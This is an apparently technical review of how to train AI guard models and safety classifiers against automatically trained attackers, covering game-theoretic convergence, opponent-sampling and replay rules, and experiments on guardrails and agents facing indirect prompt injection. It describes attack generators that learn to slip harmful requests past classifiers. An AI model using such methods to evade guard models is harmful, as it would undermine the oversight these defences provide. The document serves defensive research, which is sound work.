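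Accumulating attacks lets the classifier train against the average of past attackers, but it doesn't make the attacker train against the average of past classifiers. DuoGuard's generator trains against only the current classifier, whereas the attacker in fictitious play trains against all past classifiers equally. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover a schedule in which only the classifier trains against an average. To follow the full procedure, a developer would have to keep the old classifiers and draw one at random to score each attack. That makes sense if the developer will deploy the whole mixture of classifiers. If only the newest will be deployed, success against the old ones is a poor guide to what real attackers can do.

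### How many rounds does it take?

Robinson's proof implies that the gap after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of strategies on each side. With only ten attacks and ten classifiers, this bound shrinks as slowly as t^(−1/18). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), and nobody proved or refuted this for more than fifty years.

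*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) presents a game in which the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). In classifier terms, the defender leaves one of n topics unguarded, and an attack succeeds only if it is on that topic. The construction relies on breaking ties unhelpfully throughout. Breaking ties in a fixed order restores Karlin's rate in this game, so the conjecture might still have been true for any sensible tie-breaking rule.

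Wang ruled that out with a game that has ten strategies per side and no ties after the first move. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play moves from one copy to the next, and the time spent in each undoes progress made in the others, so the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) shows how to build games with rates of t^(−1/4), t^(−1/5) and so on without limit, again with no ties after the first move, so no single exponent can hold for all games.

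| Rate | Where it applies | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | Rock-paper-scissors with simultaneous moves | 4 times as many |
| t^(−1/3) | Wang's game with 10 strategies per side | 8 times as many |
| t^(−1/8) | Abernethy and colleagues' game with 76 strategies per side | 256 times as many |
| t^(−1/18) | Robinson's upper bound for 10 strategies per side | about 262,000 times as many |

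The slow games are contrived. In preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, games with random payoffs appeared to converge at Karlin's rate. Researchers still don't know which properties of a game guarantee that rate, and nobody has shown that the game between a guard model and its attackers has them.

Taking turns may help. In the worked example, it keeps exploitability to at most 0.3/m, which falls much faster than with simultaneous moves. Robinson also remarked that turn-taking seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Step size also matters. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t when the averages move continuously instead of in whole steps. It also describes a recent variant called anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's history plus the move the opponent would make next.

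Even Karlin's rate is slow when every round is a training run. Ming and colleagues report that the Sangfor model took six hours to train. At that speed, 900 rounds would take 225 days, not counting any time for the attacker. All of these rates describe the long run and leave out constants that depend on the game, so they give little guidance to a developer who can run only ten rounds.

### No-regret learning

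Another family of methods guarantees a convergence rate of t^(−1/2) in every finite zero-sum game. A defender's *regret* is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the single classifier that would have done best against the same attacks. A method is *no-regret* if its regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

Fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm. At every step it plays only the strategy with the best record so far, a rule called Follow-the-Leader. When two classifiers have nearly equal records, a single attack can flip the choice between them, and an opponent who foresees the flips can exploit them.

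*Multiplicative weights* changes its choice gradually. It starts with equal weights on all the classifiers and, after each round, multiplies the weight of each classifier j by

exp(−η · loss of classifier j in that round)

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. η sets how quickly the weights change. After one round against A2 with η = 1, the probabilities of C1, C2 and C3 go from a third each to 24%, 44% and 32%. Fictitious play would have put all the probability on C2.

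Low regret on both sides implies a small duality gap. Suppose neither side's regret per round is above r. The attackers' actual success rate is then at most r below what the best fixed style would have achieved against the average classifier. It is also at most r above what the best fixed classifier would have allowed against the average attacker. These two numbers are the ends of the duality gap, so the gap is at most 2r. For n strategies and losses between 0 and 1, the textbook bound for multiplicative weights with a well-chosen η is

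r ≤ √(ln n / (2t))

The multiplicative weights bound depends on the number of strategies only through its logarithm, so the bound for a thousand strategies is 2.5 times the bound for three. Daskalakis and Pan mention other no-regret methods that reach a rate of (log t)/t. In an easy game, fictitious play can still have a smaller gap than the multiplicative weights bound. After 900 rounds of the example with simultaneous moves, fictitious play's gap is 0.013, while the bound is 0.05.

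Multiplicative weights needs a list of all the strategies, which is a problem for neural networks. A developer can keep a separate weight for each classifier in a pool of saved checkpoints, but not for every classifier that a network could become. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader*, a close relative of fictitious play, avoids the list by adding random noise to the records before choosing the best strategy. It also achieves t^(−1/2), and needs only a procedure for finding best responses. But its proof assumes that this procedure works, which training a deep network doesn't guarantee. All these bounds concern the average strategy, so the developer still has to deploy a mixture or a substitute for it.

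### When best responses are only approximate

Training rarely finds an exact best response, but small errors need not prevent convergence. In *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, Leslie and Collins (2006) analysed a broader process that allows approximate best responses and slightly inaccurate averages. It converges in the same games as ordinary fictitious play, provided the errors shrink to zero over time.

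*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) turned fictitious play into a machine-learning method for games with several moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) then introduced a version in which each player has two neural networks. One learns, by trial and error, an approximate best response to the opponent's recorded behaviour. The other learns to imitate the average of all the player's past best responses, so the player doesn't need to store old checkpoints. During training on a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, each player used the average network for 90% of games and the best-response network for the rest.

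The average is only as good as the memory that the second network learns from. Heinrich and Silver gave that memory two million slots and filled it by *reservoir sampling*. Once the memory is full, the algorithm stores the nth example with probability 2,000,000/n and overwrites a random old one. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the memory, as equal weighting requires. With this rule, exploitability fell to 0.06 on the game's payoff scale, a level that exact fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. When the memory held only the most recent examples, training diverged. Distilling a guard model from only the latest few checkpoints is similar, but a poker result can't show how much harm it would do there. Fictitious play is no longer the strongest approach in poker, where *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* reports better results with a regret-based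 method.

Larger errors are more dangerous, especially on the attacker's side. Suppose the attacker's training never discovers A3 in the three-by-three game. Fictitious play then converges on the remaining game, where the defender's best mixture is one-third C1 and two-thirds C2. A1 and A2 each succeed 30% of the time against this mixture, which looks better for the defender than the 40% achievable in the full game. The two bounds on the value also meet at 30%, so the usual convergence test doesn't reveal the problem. An outside attacker who thought of A3 would succeed 60% of the time against the same mixture.

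## Which past attackers should be sampled, and how often?

Fictitious play's convergence guarantee in zero-sum games relies on weighting all past attackers equally, but equal weights mean the classifier trains as much against a weak attacker from the first round as against the newest one. A developer who can run only ten or twenty rounds may get a better classifier by favouring the attackers that still get past it.

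Number the k attackers in the pool from oldest to newest, and let s(i) be attacker i's success rate against the classifier now in training. A sampling rule gives each attacker a weight w(i), and the classifier trains to minimize

w(1) · s(1) + w(2) · s(2) + … + w(k) · s(k)

The table shows how each of the main rules sets the weights and how many attacker-classifier pairings a developer must test in round k to use it.

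| Rule | Weight of attacker i | Newest attacker's share when k = 10 | Pairings to test in round k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/k | 10% | 0 |
| Recent window (newest half) | 2/k for the newest half, 0 for the rest | 20% | 0 |
| Fixed share (half) | 1/2 for the newest, 1/(2(k−1)) for each other | 50% | 0 |
| Success weights | s(i)^p divided by the sum of all s(j)^p | depends on s | k |
| Solved mixture | attacker's equilibrium strategy in the cross-play table | depends on the table | 2k − 1 |

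### How far back to go

A recent window drops the oldest attackers and weights the rest equally. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested windows of different lengths on simulated sumo wrestlers, some with a four-legged body (the "ant") and some with a two-legged one (the "humanoid"). If v is the opponent's newest version, each training bout drew an opponent at random from versions δv to v. The four resulting wrestlers of each body type then fought one another, with these average results (the remaining bouts were draws):

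| δ | Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Newest only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.8 | Newest fifth | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| 0.0 | Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that training against only the newest opponent works worst. Agents trained that way did win least often, though only by a small margin for the ant, and the humanoid trained against opponents from the whole history lost just as often as the one trained against only the newest. They suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns little from it, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still hard to beat. Each setting seems to rest on a single training run, so the exact ranking may be partly due to luck.

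Their explanation suggests that developers check how often the current classifier blocks what the early attackers write. If it blocks nearly everything, those attackers resemble the fallen humanoid, and sampling all past attackers equally wastes much of the training. If the early attackers still get through occasionally, they are worth keeping.

Training only against a window of recent attackers can leave the classifier weak against any attacker that has left the window, which is the same danger as in latest-only training. Suppose both sides in the three-by-three game train against the other side's last two checkpoints. The best response to A2 and A3 is C3, which lets A1 through 70% of the time. A1 is then the attacker's best response to C2 and C3, so it re-enters the window and A2 drops out. The best response to A3 and A1 is C1, which lets A2 through 70% of the time, so each new classifier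 is weakest against the attacker that the window has just dropped.

### Reserving a share for the newest attacker

If all attackers are sampled equally, the classifier adapts more slowly to new tactics as the pool grows. A developer can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of training, often half, for the newest attacker and spreading the rest over the older ones. But once the pool is large, the classifier trains very little against each older attacker. If a hundred of them share half the training, each gets 0.5%.

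A fixed share can be combined with any rule for sampling the older attackers. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's main agents played some of their games against current main agents and the rest against past players, and they played more often against the past players that beat them more often.

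### Weighting attackers by their success

DeepMind called the second part *prioritized fictitious self-play*. It makes the probability of meeting each opponent proportional to that opponent's win rate against the agent. For a classifier, the win rate becomes the attack success rate:

w(i) = s(i)^p / (s(1)^p + … + s(k)^p)

Setting p = 1 gives the proportional rule, and a larger p concentrates training on the most successful attackers. For example, suppose three past attackers beat the classifier 10%, 70% and 40% of the time. With p = 1, the rates add up to 1.2, so the weights are 0.1/1.2, 0.7/1.2 and 0.4/1.2, or 8%, 58% and 33%. With p = 2, squaring the rates gives 0.01, 0.49 and 0.16, and the weights become 2%, 74% and 24%.

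The exponent has a useful interpretation if the developer measures the success rates again after every small update of the classifier. A small change Δs(i) in each rate changes the sum of s(i)^(p+1) by

(p + 1) · (s(1)^p · Δs(1) + … + s(k)^p · Δs(k))

This is the weighted objective, up to a constant factor. Training with these weights therefore pushes down the sum of s(i)^(p+1). When p = 0, that is the sum of the success rates, and as p grows, the most successful attacker increasingly dominates it. So p lets a developer move gradually from average-case to worst-case training.

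Training can cycle if the developer updates the weights only after each classifier has trained to a best response. The success rates of 10%, 70% and 40% are those against C1 in the three-by-three game. Training the next classifier to a best response against the squared weights gives C2. The weights from C2 then lead to C3, and those from C3 lead back to C1. This is the same cycle as in latest-only training, even though all three attackers stay in the pool. Giving half the weight to the newest attacker and a quarter to each of the others also produces this cycle. Fictitious play avoids it because its average changes less with every round, whereas success weights can change as much in round 100 as in round 1.

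In the example, small steps fix this if the defender can shift gradually from one classifier to another, as it can when it uses a mixture of classifiers. The example's three success rates always add up to 120%, so the sum of their squares is smallest at the equilibrium, where each is 40%. Developers who retrain a guard model from scratch each round can't take small steps and might do better to average the success weights over several rounds.

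Weighting attackers by success rate can also go wrong at both extremes. An attacker whose success rate falls to zero gets no more training time, so the classifier may lose its ability to stop it. Retesting that attacker would reveal the problem, but a developer who saves computing time by testing only the attackers still in use would miss it. An attacker may instead succeed nearly always because its texts are no longer harmful but are still labeled harmful. It then gets the most weight despite having the worst labels, and the classifier learns to block harmless text. Capping any single attacker's weight limits the damage, as does checking a sample of the most successful attacks by hand.

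Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of their set-up, with one map, one match-up and less training. The table gives each agent's Elo rating (the measure of playing strength used in chess) and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Strength | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
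| Newest only | 1519 | 46% |
| Equal weights | 1143 | about 70% |
| Success weights | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half newest, half success weights | 1540 | about 70% |

Training a StarCraft agent against only its newest opponent made it strong, but it forgot how to beat older ones. Sampling all past opponents equally prevented the forgetting but made the agent much weaker. Sampling them according to their success recovered a third of the lost strength. Only the rule that combined success weighting with a reserved share for the newest opponent did well on both measures. This is the clearest published evidence for reserving such a share, but it may not carry over to safety classifiers. The StarCraft agent plays against copies of itself, whereas a guard model and an attack generator perform different tasks, and one can become much stronger than the other.

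The kinds of agents in the pool mattered too. The full system also trained *main exploiters*, which played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and *league exploiters*, which looked for weaknesses shared by the whole pool. Both periodically restarted from an earlier model to find new strategies. In the simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' strength from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The equivalent for a guard model would be to restart the attack generator regularly instead of always continuing from the last checkpoint, which may be stuck on one kind of attack.

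### Solving the cross-play table

Success weights depend only on results against the current classifier. The last rule in the opening table instead uses the results of every saved attacker against every saved classifier. It treats these cross-play results as the payoffs of a small game, solves the game, and samples attackers according to the attacker's equilibrium strategy.

McMahan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2003 as the *double oracle* algorithm. It repeats four steps:

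1. Fill in the table for the attackers and classifiers found so far.
2. Compute the equilibrium of that table, which gives a mixture of attackers x* and a mixture of classifiers y*.
3. Find the best classifier against x* and the best attacker against y*, searching among all possible strategies.
4. Add whatever is new to the pools. If nothing is new, stop.

For example, let the pools contain A2, A3, C1 and C2. The table then has four entries:

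| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the attacker plays A2 with probability q and A3 otherwise, C1 lets through a fraction 0.4 + 0.3q of attacks and C2 lets through 0.7 − 0.6q. The attacker wants to maximize the smaller of these, which is highest where they are equal, at q = 1/3. The solved mixture is therefore one-third A2 and two-thirds A3, and its value is 0.5 because C1 and C2 each let through 50% of its attacks. C3, the best response to this mixture, lets through only (1/3) × 0.4 + (2/3) × 0.1 = 20% and joins the pool.

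The rest of the run goes like this:

| Pools | Attacker mixture | Classifier mixture | Value of the table | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3 and C1, C2 | 1/3 A2, 2/3 A3 | 2/3 C1, 1/3 C2 | 50% | C3 |
| A2, A3 and C1, C2, C3 | 2/3 A2, 1/3 A3 | 1/3 C2, 2/3 C3 | 30% | A1 |
| All six | Equal | Equal | 40% | None |

The algorithm stops at the exact equilibrium, while fictitious play keeps producing more copies of the same six models. It can stop there because, if neither side has a better strategy anywhere in the full game, the small table's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of that game. As with fictitious play, the value can look too good while an attack style is missing, which is why it fell to 30% in the second row, before the table included A1.

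Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the double oracle algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games, but may have to add every strategy first. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, which has the same structure as the three-by-three game. The hope is that larger games have equilibria that use only a small fraction of the possible strategies. They cite evidence that many games do, but nobody knows whether this is true of attacks on guard models.

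Their own method, *policy-space response oracles*, makes the idea usable with neural networks. It replaces the exact search in step 3 with reinforcement learning, which trains an approximate best response to the current mixture, and it fills in the table with results from simulated games. The developer can also choose how to turn the table into weights, which makes it easy to compare sampling rules within one system. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives latest-only training, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle algorithm.

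Approximate best responses weaken the guarantee. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that the method still converges if the new strategies aren't best responses, as long as each round adds strategies that the pool didn't have. In a finite game, this works because the pool eventually contains every strategy, so it offers little assurance when a guard model is trained for only ten rounds. The guarantees also apply mainly to two-player zero-sum games, and *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that they don't hold outside that setting.

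### When a solved mixture ignores an attacker

An equilibrium can give an attacker zero weight. For example, if A1 is in the pool when the only classifiers are C1 and C2, it succeeds 20% of the time against their equilibrium mixture, while A2 and A3 each succeed 50% of the time. A1 therefore gets zero weight, and the next classifier added is C3, which A1 beats 70% of the time. When the developer solves the table again, A1's weight rises to a third, which corrects the mistake. This works only if the developer has kept A1, so a weight of zero isn't a good reason to delete a checkpoint.

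Lanctot and colleagues describe the general problem as overfitting. A best response to an equilibrium mixture gets no practice in situations that the mixture never produces. Their solution is to set a minimum probability for every strategy in the pool:

w(i) ≥ γ / (number of strategies in the pool)

With γ = 0.4 and three attackers, each is sampled at least 13% of the time. Man and colleagues use a similar minimum when they train their guardrail. The minimum wouldn't change the outcome in the previous example. C3 would still be the best response because no available classifier handles all three attackers well. The minimum helps when the classifier has spare capacity, because it could then learn to stop A1 without doing much worse elsewhere, but only if A1 appears in the training data.

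In tests on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while γ = 0.1 won the most against fixed, weaker opponents. Solved mixtures reduced exploitability faster at first than Heinrich and Silver's neural version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up lower. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because fictitious play learned an average strategy for each situation within a game, while their method picked one whole policy at the start and kept to it. This disadvantage might not carry over to a guard model that makes only one decision per text, because it has no later moves to mix over. For a developer with few rounds, the early speed is more relevant than the final level.

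### How many tests a cross-play table needs

A table of k attackers against k classifiers has k² entries. If each round adds one attacker and one classifier, round k adds 2k − 1 entries, because the new attacker is tested against all k classifiers and the new classifier against the k − 1 older attackers. After 20 rounds, the developer has tested 400 pairings. At 500 attempts per pairing, that takes 200,000 attempts, and a measured rate near 50% for a single pairing still has a standard error of about two percentage points.

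Success weights need only the current classifier's results against each attacker. This comes to 210 pairings over the same 20 rounds, which reduces the number of pairings by only about half. The bigger practical difference is that the developer doesn't have to keep and run old classifiers.

The compute needed for each attempt depends on the defender. For a guard model, the developer can have each attacker write 500 texts once and give the same texts to every classifier. The 200,000 attempts then require only 10,000 generated texts, plus one quick classification per attempt. This doesn't work if the attacker changes its text in response to the classifier. If the defender is a language model that refuses harmful requests, it has to write an answer to every attempt, and a judge has to read each answer.

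*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies filling the table as the most compute-intensive part of policy-space response oracles in games, and proposes to do without it. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) adds that training the best responses also takes a lot of data and may not produce good ones. For guard models, training probably takes longer than filling the table, since a round can take hours while classifying a few thousand texts takes minutes. Vinyals and colleagues ended up with almost 900 players, or about 400,000 possible pairs. They ran a tournament among all the players to analyse the results, but their sampling rule didn't depend on it.

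A developer can also estimate the weights without a table. In a second version of their method, Lanctot and colleagues update each opponent's weight during training, using the results of individual games. A classifier's training batches already show which attackers got through, so these measurements would take almost no extra computation. They would be noisier for rarely sampled attackers, which is another reason to set a minimum weight.

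### Storing attacks instead of attackers

Many systems keep the texts that past attackers wrote but not the attackers themselves, which could adapt to the current classifier with more training. A classifier could learn to recognize a thousand stored texts without learning to recognize the tactic behind them. To check for this, the developer can have the old attacker write a new batch and compare its success rate with that of the stored texts. This requires a saved copy of the attacker. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with a few megabytes for a thousand texts.

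An early and influential rule for sampling stored attacks comes from *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016). One network made computer-generated images look more realistic, while a second learned to tell them from real photographs. The second network tended to forget old flaws, which the first could then reintroduce. Old images remained valid training examples because a fake image stays fake, just as a harmful request stays harmful. So half of each batch of b fake images came from the current version of the first network, and half came from a buffer of B older images. After each step, b/2 new images replaced b/2 random images in the buffer.

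This gives the newest generator a fixed share, but random replacement weights its history towards recent images. A stored image survives each step with probability 1 − b/(2B), where b is the batch size and B is the buffer size. With a buffer of 1,000 images and batches of 100, that is 95%, so half the images from any step are gone after about 14 steps and more than 99% are gone after 100. A developer who wants equal weights over the whole history should use reservoir sampling instead, as Heinrich and Silver did.

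Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a rule that considers both age and difficulty. They turned language models of many sizes into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, and then trained them against an automated attack. Each round went as follows:

1. The attack produced 200 new examples aimed at the current classifier, which joined the pool.
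2. The classifier trained on 1,000 examples. In round r, the smaller of 800 and 200r were attacks from the pool, and the rest were ordinary examples.
3. Once the pool held more than 800 attacks, the rule ranked them by the classifier's loss and by recency, and averaged the two ranks. An attack with average rank R had a sampling weight of exp(0.005 · R), where higher ranks mean a higher loss or a more recent attack.

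If an old attack's loss rank stays the same, each round pushes it 200 places down the recency ranking, so its average rank falls by 100. Its weight relative to the newest attacks is multiplied by exp(−0.5), or 61%, each round and is down to 3% after seven rounds. An attack that the classifier has started to get wrong again can make up for this by rising in the loss ranking, but only in a small pool. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds, by which time the pool held 12,000 attacks. Even if a first-round attack then had the highest loss, its weight would be about ten trillion times smaller than that of a new attack with a similar loss. By that point the rule works much like sampling only from recent attacks and can't bring a forgotten attack back into training.

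Training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and more rounds brought it below 5%. The sampling rule can't have contributed much to the early gains, because the first four rounds used the whole pool. The largest model trained for only five rounds. Howe and colleagues didn't compare different rules. Any pool is limited to what past attackers have tried, and they did test the effect of that limit. All the training attacks added text at the end of the input, and none of the classifiers reliably withstood attacks that added it at the beginning.

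### Replaying the hardest cases

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safety Self-Play, which removes attacks from its pool once the defender can handle them. One language model plays both attacker and defender, and a judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The defender's reward falls in steps of 0.25, from 1 for a safe answer to 0 for a fully harmful one, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's. Attacks that leave the defender with a reward below 0.5 go into the pool. A second pool holds the harmful goals for which the attacker failed to write a good attack.

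The system chooses what to replay with an *upper confidence bound*, a method for balancing options known to be valuable against options that it has rarely tried:

priority of item i = (1 − r(i)) + √2 · √(ln N / (n(i) + 1))

Here r(i) is the item's most recent reward, n(i) is the number of times the system has replayed it, and N is the number of items in the pool. After each replay, the judge scores the new answer, and that score replaces r(i). The item leaves the pool if its reward has reached 0.5.

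In practice the second term dominates. Each pool levelled off at about 80 items, which gives a never-replayed item a bonus of 2.96. One replay lowers the bonus to 2.09 and a second lowers it to 1.71. Everything in the defender's pool has a reward of 0 or 0.25, so the first term can differ by at most 0.25 between two items. The rule therefore mostly replays whatever it has replayed least, and difficulty matters only between items that it has already replayed a few times. (The paper's pseudocode defines N as the total number of replays, which would eventually make the bonus even larger.)

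Wang and colleagues also trained versions with no replay and with uniform replay. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over six attack methods.

| Model | No replay | Uniform replay | Priority replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |

Some of the benefit of replay may come from extra training, since replayed cases are added to the normal batches. The comparison between uniform and priority replay is fairer. Priority replay roughly halved the attack success rate on two models, but it barely helped on Mistral, where uniform replay did slightly better against three of the six attacks. The Vicuna average for priority replay is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 5.1% for one attack and its replay comparison gives 10.1%. With the lower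 figure, the average would be 5.7%.

Removing solved attacks keeps the pool small and focused, and most early failures had left it by the end of training. But a single safe answer is enough to remove an attack, even though the same model may answer differently the next time. The system then never tests that attack again unless the attacker rediscovers it. A developer could archive the removed attacks and retest a random sample every few rounds, returning any that work again to the pool.

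## What do experiments on guard models show about keeping past attackers?

The best evidence for sampling past opponents comes from poker and StarCraft II. A controlled test on guard models would train two guards on the same amount of data and against equally strong attackers, with only one of them trained against old attackers. Few experiments come close to this design. A developer who starts keeping old attackers usually also gets more attacks to train on or a better attacker, and either could make a guard more robust by itself.

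### Replacing the pool with the newest opponent

Man and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their guardrail, FORK, is a language model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. It explains its rejections in a message that the attacker can also read. Training rewrites the guardrail's instructions, which are a library of short rules called skills. Each skill states when it applies, when it doesn't, and what to do. The attacker has its own skill library, and both libraries start empty.

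The training material is 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless task and a harmful one in the same simulated environment. Both may involve the same kind of action, such as updating a scheduled payment, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking that kind of action altogether. A round for the guardrail goes as follows:

1. The system picks at most three attackers from the solved mixture, with its small equal share for every checkpoint.
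2. Each attacker gets five tries at each harmful task and adapts to the guardrail's messages along the way.
3. A program inspects the simulated environment to see which harmful and harmless tasks took effect.
4. A language model compares the successes and failures, writes down lessons, and revises the guardrail's skills.

Attacker rounds work the same way with the roles swapped, except that the attacker learns only from what a real attacker could observe. The two sides alternate for four rounds each.

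Man and colleagues measured what the pool contributes by repeating the training with the newest opponent in place of the solved mixture. They tested the results on two benchmarks, FORK-World and AgentDojo. In FORK-World, which they built, the attacker adapts to every message and succeeds if any of five attempts works. AgentDojo replays fixed attacks.

| Guardrail | Attack success, FORK-World | Harmless tasks completed under attack, FORK-World | Attack success, AgentDojo |
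|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, explains rejections | 39.3% | 60.1% | 2.7% |
| Trained against the initial attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% | 2.1% |
| Trained against the newest opponent | 36.2% | 67.5% | 1.7% |
| Trained against the pool | 31.1% | 68.4% | 1.1% |
| Untrained, gives one fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 1.2% |

Training against the pool lowered the attack success rate on FORK-World by 8.2 points from the untrained guardrail's 39.3%. With only the newest opponent, the reduction was 3.1 points. Training against the initial attacker, which never improved, reduced it by 3.5 points. So a stream of new attackers did no more to prevent breaches than a single weak one, unless the guardrail also kept practising against old attackers. (It did help the agent finish more harmless tasks.)

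Even the best trained version let through slightly more attacks than an untrained guardrail that gives the same message for every rejection. But with the trained version, the agent completed 68.4% of its harmless tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% with the untrained one, because the trained version's messages told it how to correct a rejected action.

The 5.1-point gap between the pool and the newest opponent is only suggestive. It amounts to about 24 of the 474 scenarios, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about three points, or somewhat less because both guardrails faced the same scenarios. Each variant was trained only once, so this standard error leaves out chance variation between training runs, which could be large. In support of their result, Man and colleagues point out that every change they made to the training method raised attack success and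 lowered harmless-task completion on both benchmarks.

The comparison also changes more than the guardrail's access to old attackers. The pool version may have learned from more episodes, because it could use up to three opponents per round while the other version could use only one. The attacker also lost its access to old guardrails, which may have made it a less useful opponent to train against. And since no variant sampled the pool with equal weights, the experiment can't show whether solving the table for weights works any better.

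### An old attacker that came back

Man and colleagues also tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail on the 65 training pairs. The table numbers each side's checkpoints in order of training.

| Guardrail | Average attack success over all attackers | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.0% | Attacker 3 |
| Guardrail 1 | 36.5% | Attacker 3 |
| Guardrail 2 | 32.7% | Attacker 3 |
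| Guardrail 3 | between 32.7% and 37.5% | Attacker 2 |
| Guardrail 4 | between 32.7% and 37.5% | Attacker 4 |

The guardrail stopped improving after its second round. The attacker kept making small gains against the current guardrail, of 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. A single task pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so two of these gains are one pair each.

Attacker 2 succeeded 31.2% of the time against guardrail 2, which was trained right after attacker 2 appeared. It must have succeeded at least 39.1% of the time against guardrail 3, because it was stronger than attacker 4, which reached 39.1%. The guardrail had partly learned to stop attacker 2, but one update later the attacker was more successful again, even though it was still in the pool.

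The sampling rule is a likely explanation for the relapse. When guardrail 3 was about to train, attacker 3 was the strongest attacker against all three existing guardrails. Such an attacker gets the whole equilibrium mixture, so attacker 2 had only its part of the small equal share. If the table during training looked like the one measured afterwards, that round was in effect latest-only training. A larger minimum weight might have prevented the relapse. But the rise comes to only about five task pairs, and attackers' performance varies from one run to the next, so chance could account for some of it.

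Man and colleagues deployed guardrail 2, the product of the fourth of eight updates. It had the lowest average attack success rate, the lowest worst case (35.9%) and the highest completion of harmless tasks under attack. The last checkpoint, after four more updates, did no better on any of these measures. Man and colleagues chose guardrail 2 using the same pairs they had trained on, so the 32.7% is a poor estimate of how it would do on new tasks. The tests on FORK-World and the other benchmarks are a better guide because the guardrail was frozen before they were run.

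### Does the defender or the attacker need the history?

In fictitious play, both sides train against old opponents, but in many practical systems only the defender does. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such system, ARLAS. Its attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while using its tools, such as a web page, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The agent must finish its task without obeying those instructions. The agent itself is the defender, so there is no separate guard.

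*AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes ARLAS as a zero-sum game in which attacker and agent take turns training, and the agent trains against all earlier attacker checkpoints. *AdvSim2Real* instead keeps old attack texts and reruns them against the current agent to update their labels, because an attack that worked on an earlier version of the agent may no longer work. Replaying a harmful request to a classifier takes less computation, because the request's correct label never changes and doesn't have to be recomputed.

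Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested directly which side benefits from a history. They trained two copies of a nine-billion-parameter model, one as the attacker and one as a tool-using agent, with reinforcement learning. The attacker can plant several instructions during one task and adapt each to how the agent responded to earlier ones. Episodes with an attack came in four kinds:

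| Pairing | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Current attacker against current defender | 40% |
| Old attacker against current defender | 25% |
| Current attacker against old defender | 25% |
| Fixed attack template against current defender | 10% |

The defender learns in every pairing except the one with its own old versions. Of the attacks it trains on, 53% therefore come from the newest attacker, 33% from old attackers and 13% from templates. This is close to the half-and-half split that worked best in the StarCraft experiment.

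Each side's pool has four slots for old checkpoints, and checkpoints with higher average rewards are more likely to fill them. Once there are enough candidates, the half with lower average rewards is excluded. An attacker's reward is its success rate against the defenders it faced, so an old attacker's average may include wins against defenders weaker than the current one. An attacker with a low average reward can also be excluded even if it is the only one that exploits a particular weakness.

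Zhang and colleagues then compared four versions of the training. The versions that used old opponents all used them in the same total share of episodes. They measured the share of tasks that the defender completed without the attack succeeding.

| Who trains against old opponents | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51.73% |
| Defender only, as in ARLAS | 52.15% |
| Attacker only | 52.65% |
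| Both sides | 54.09% |

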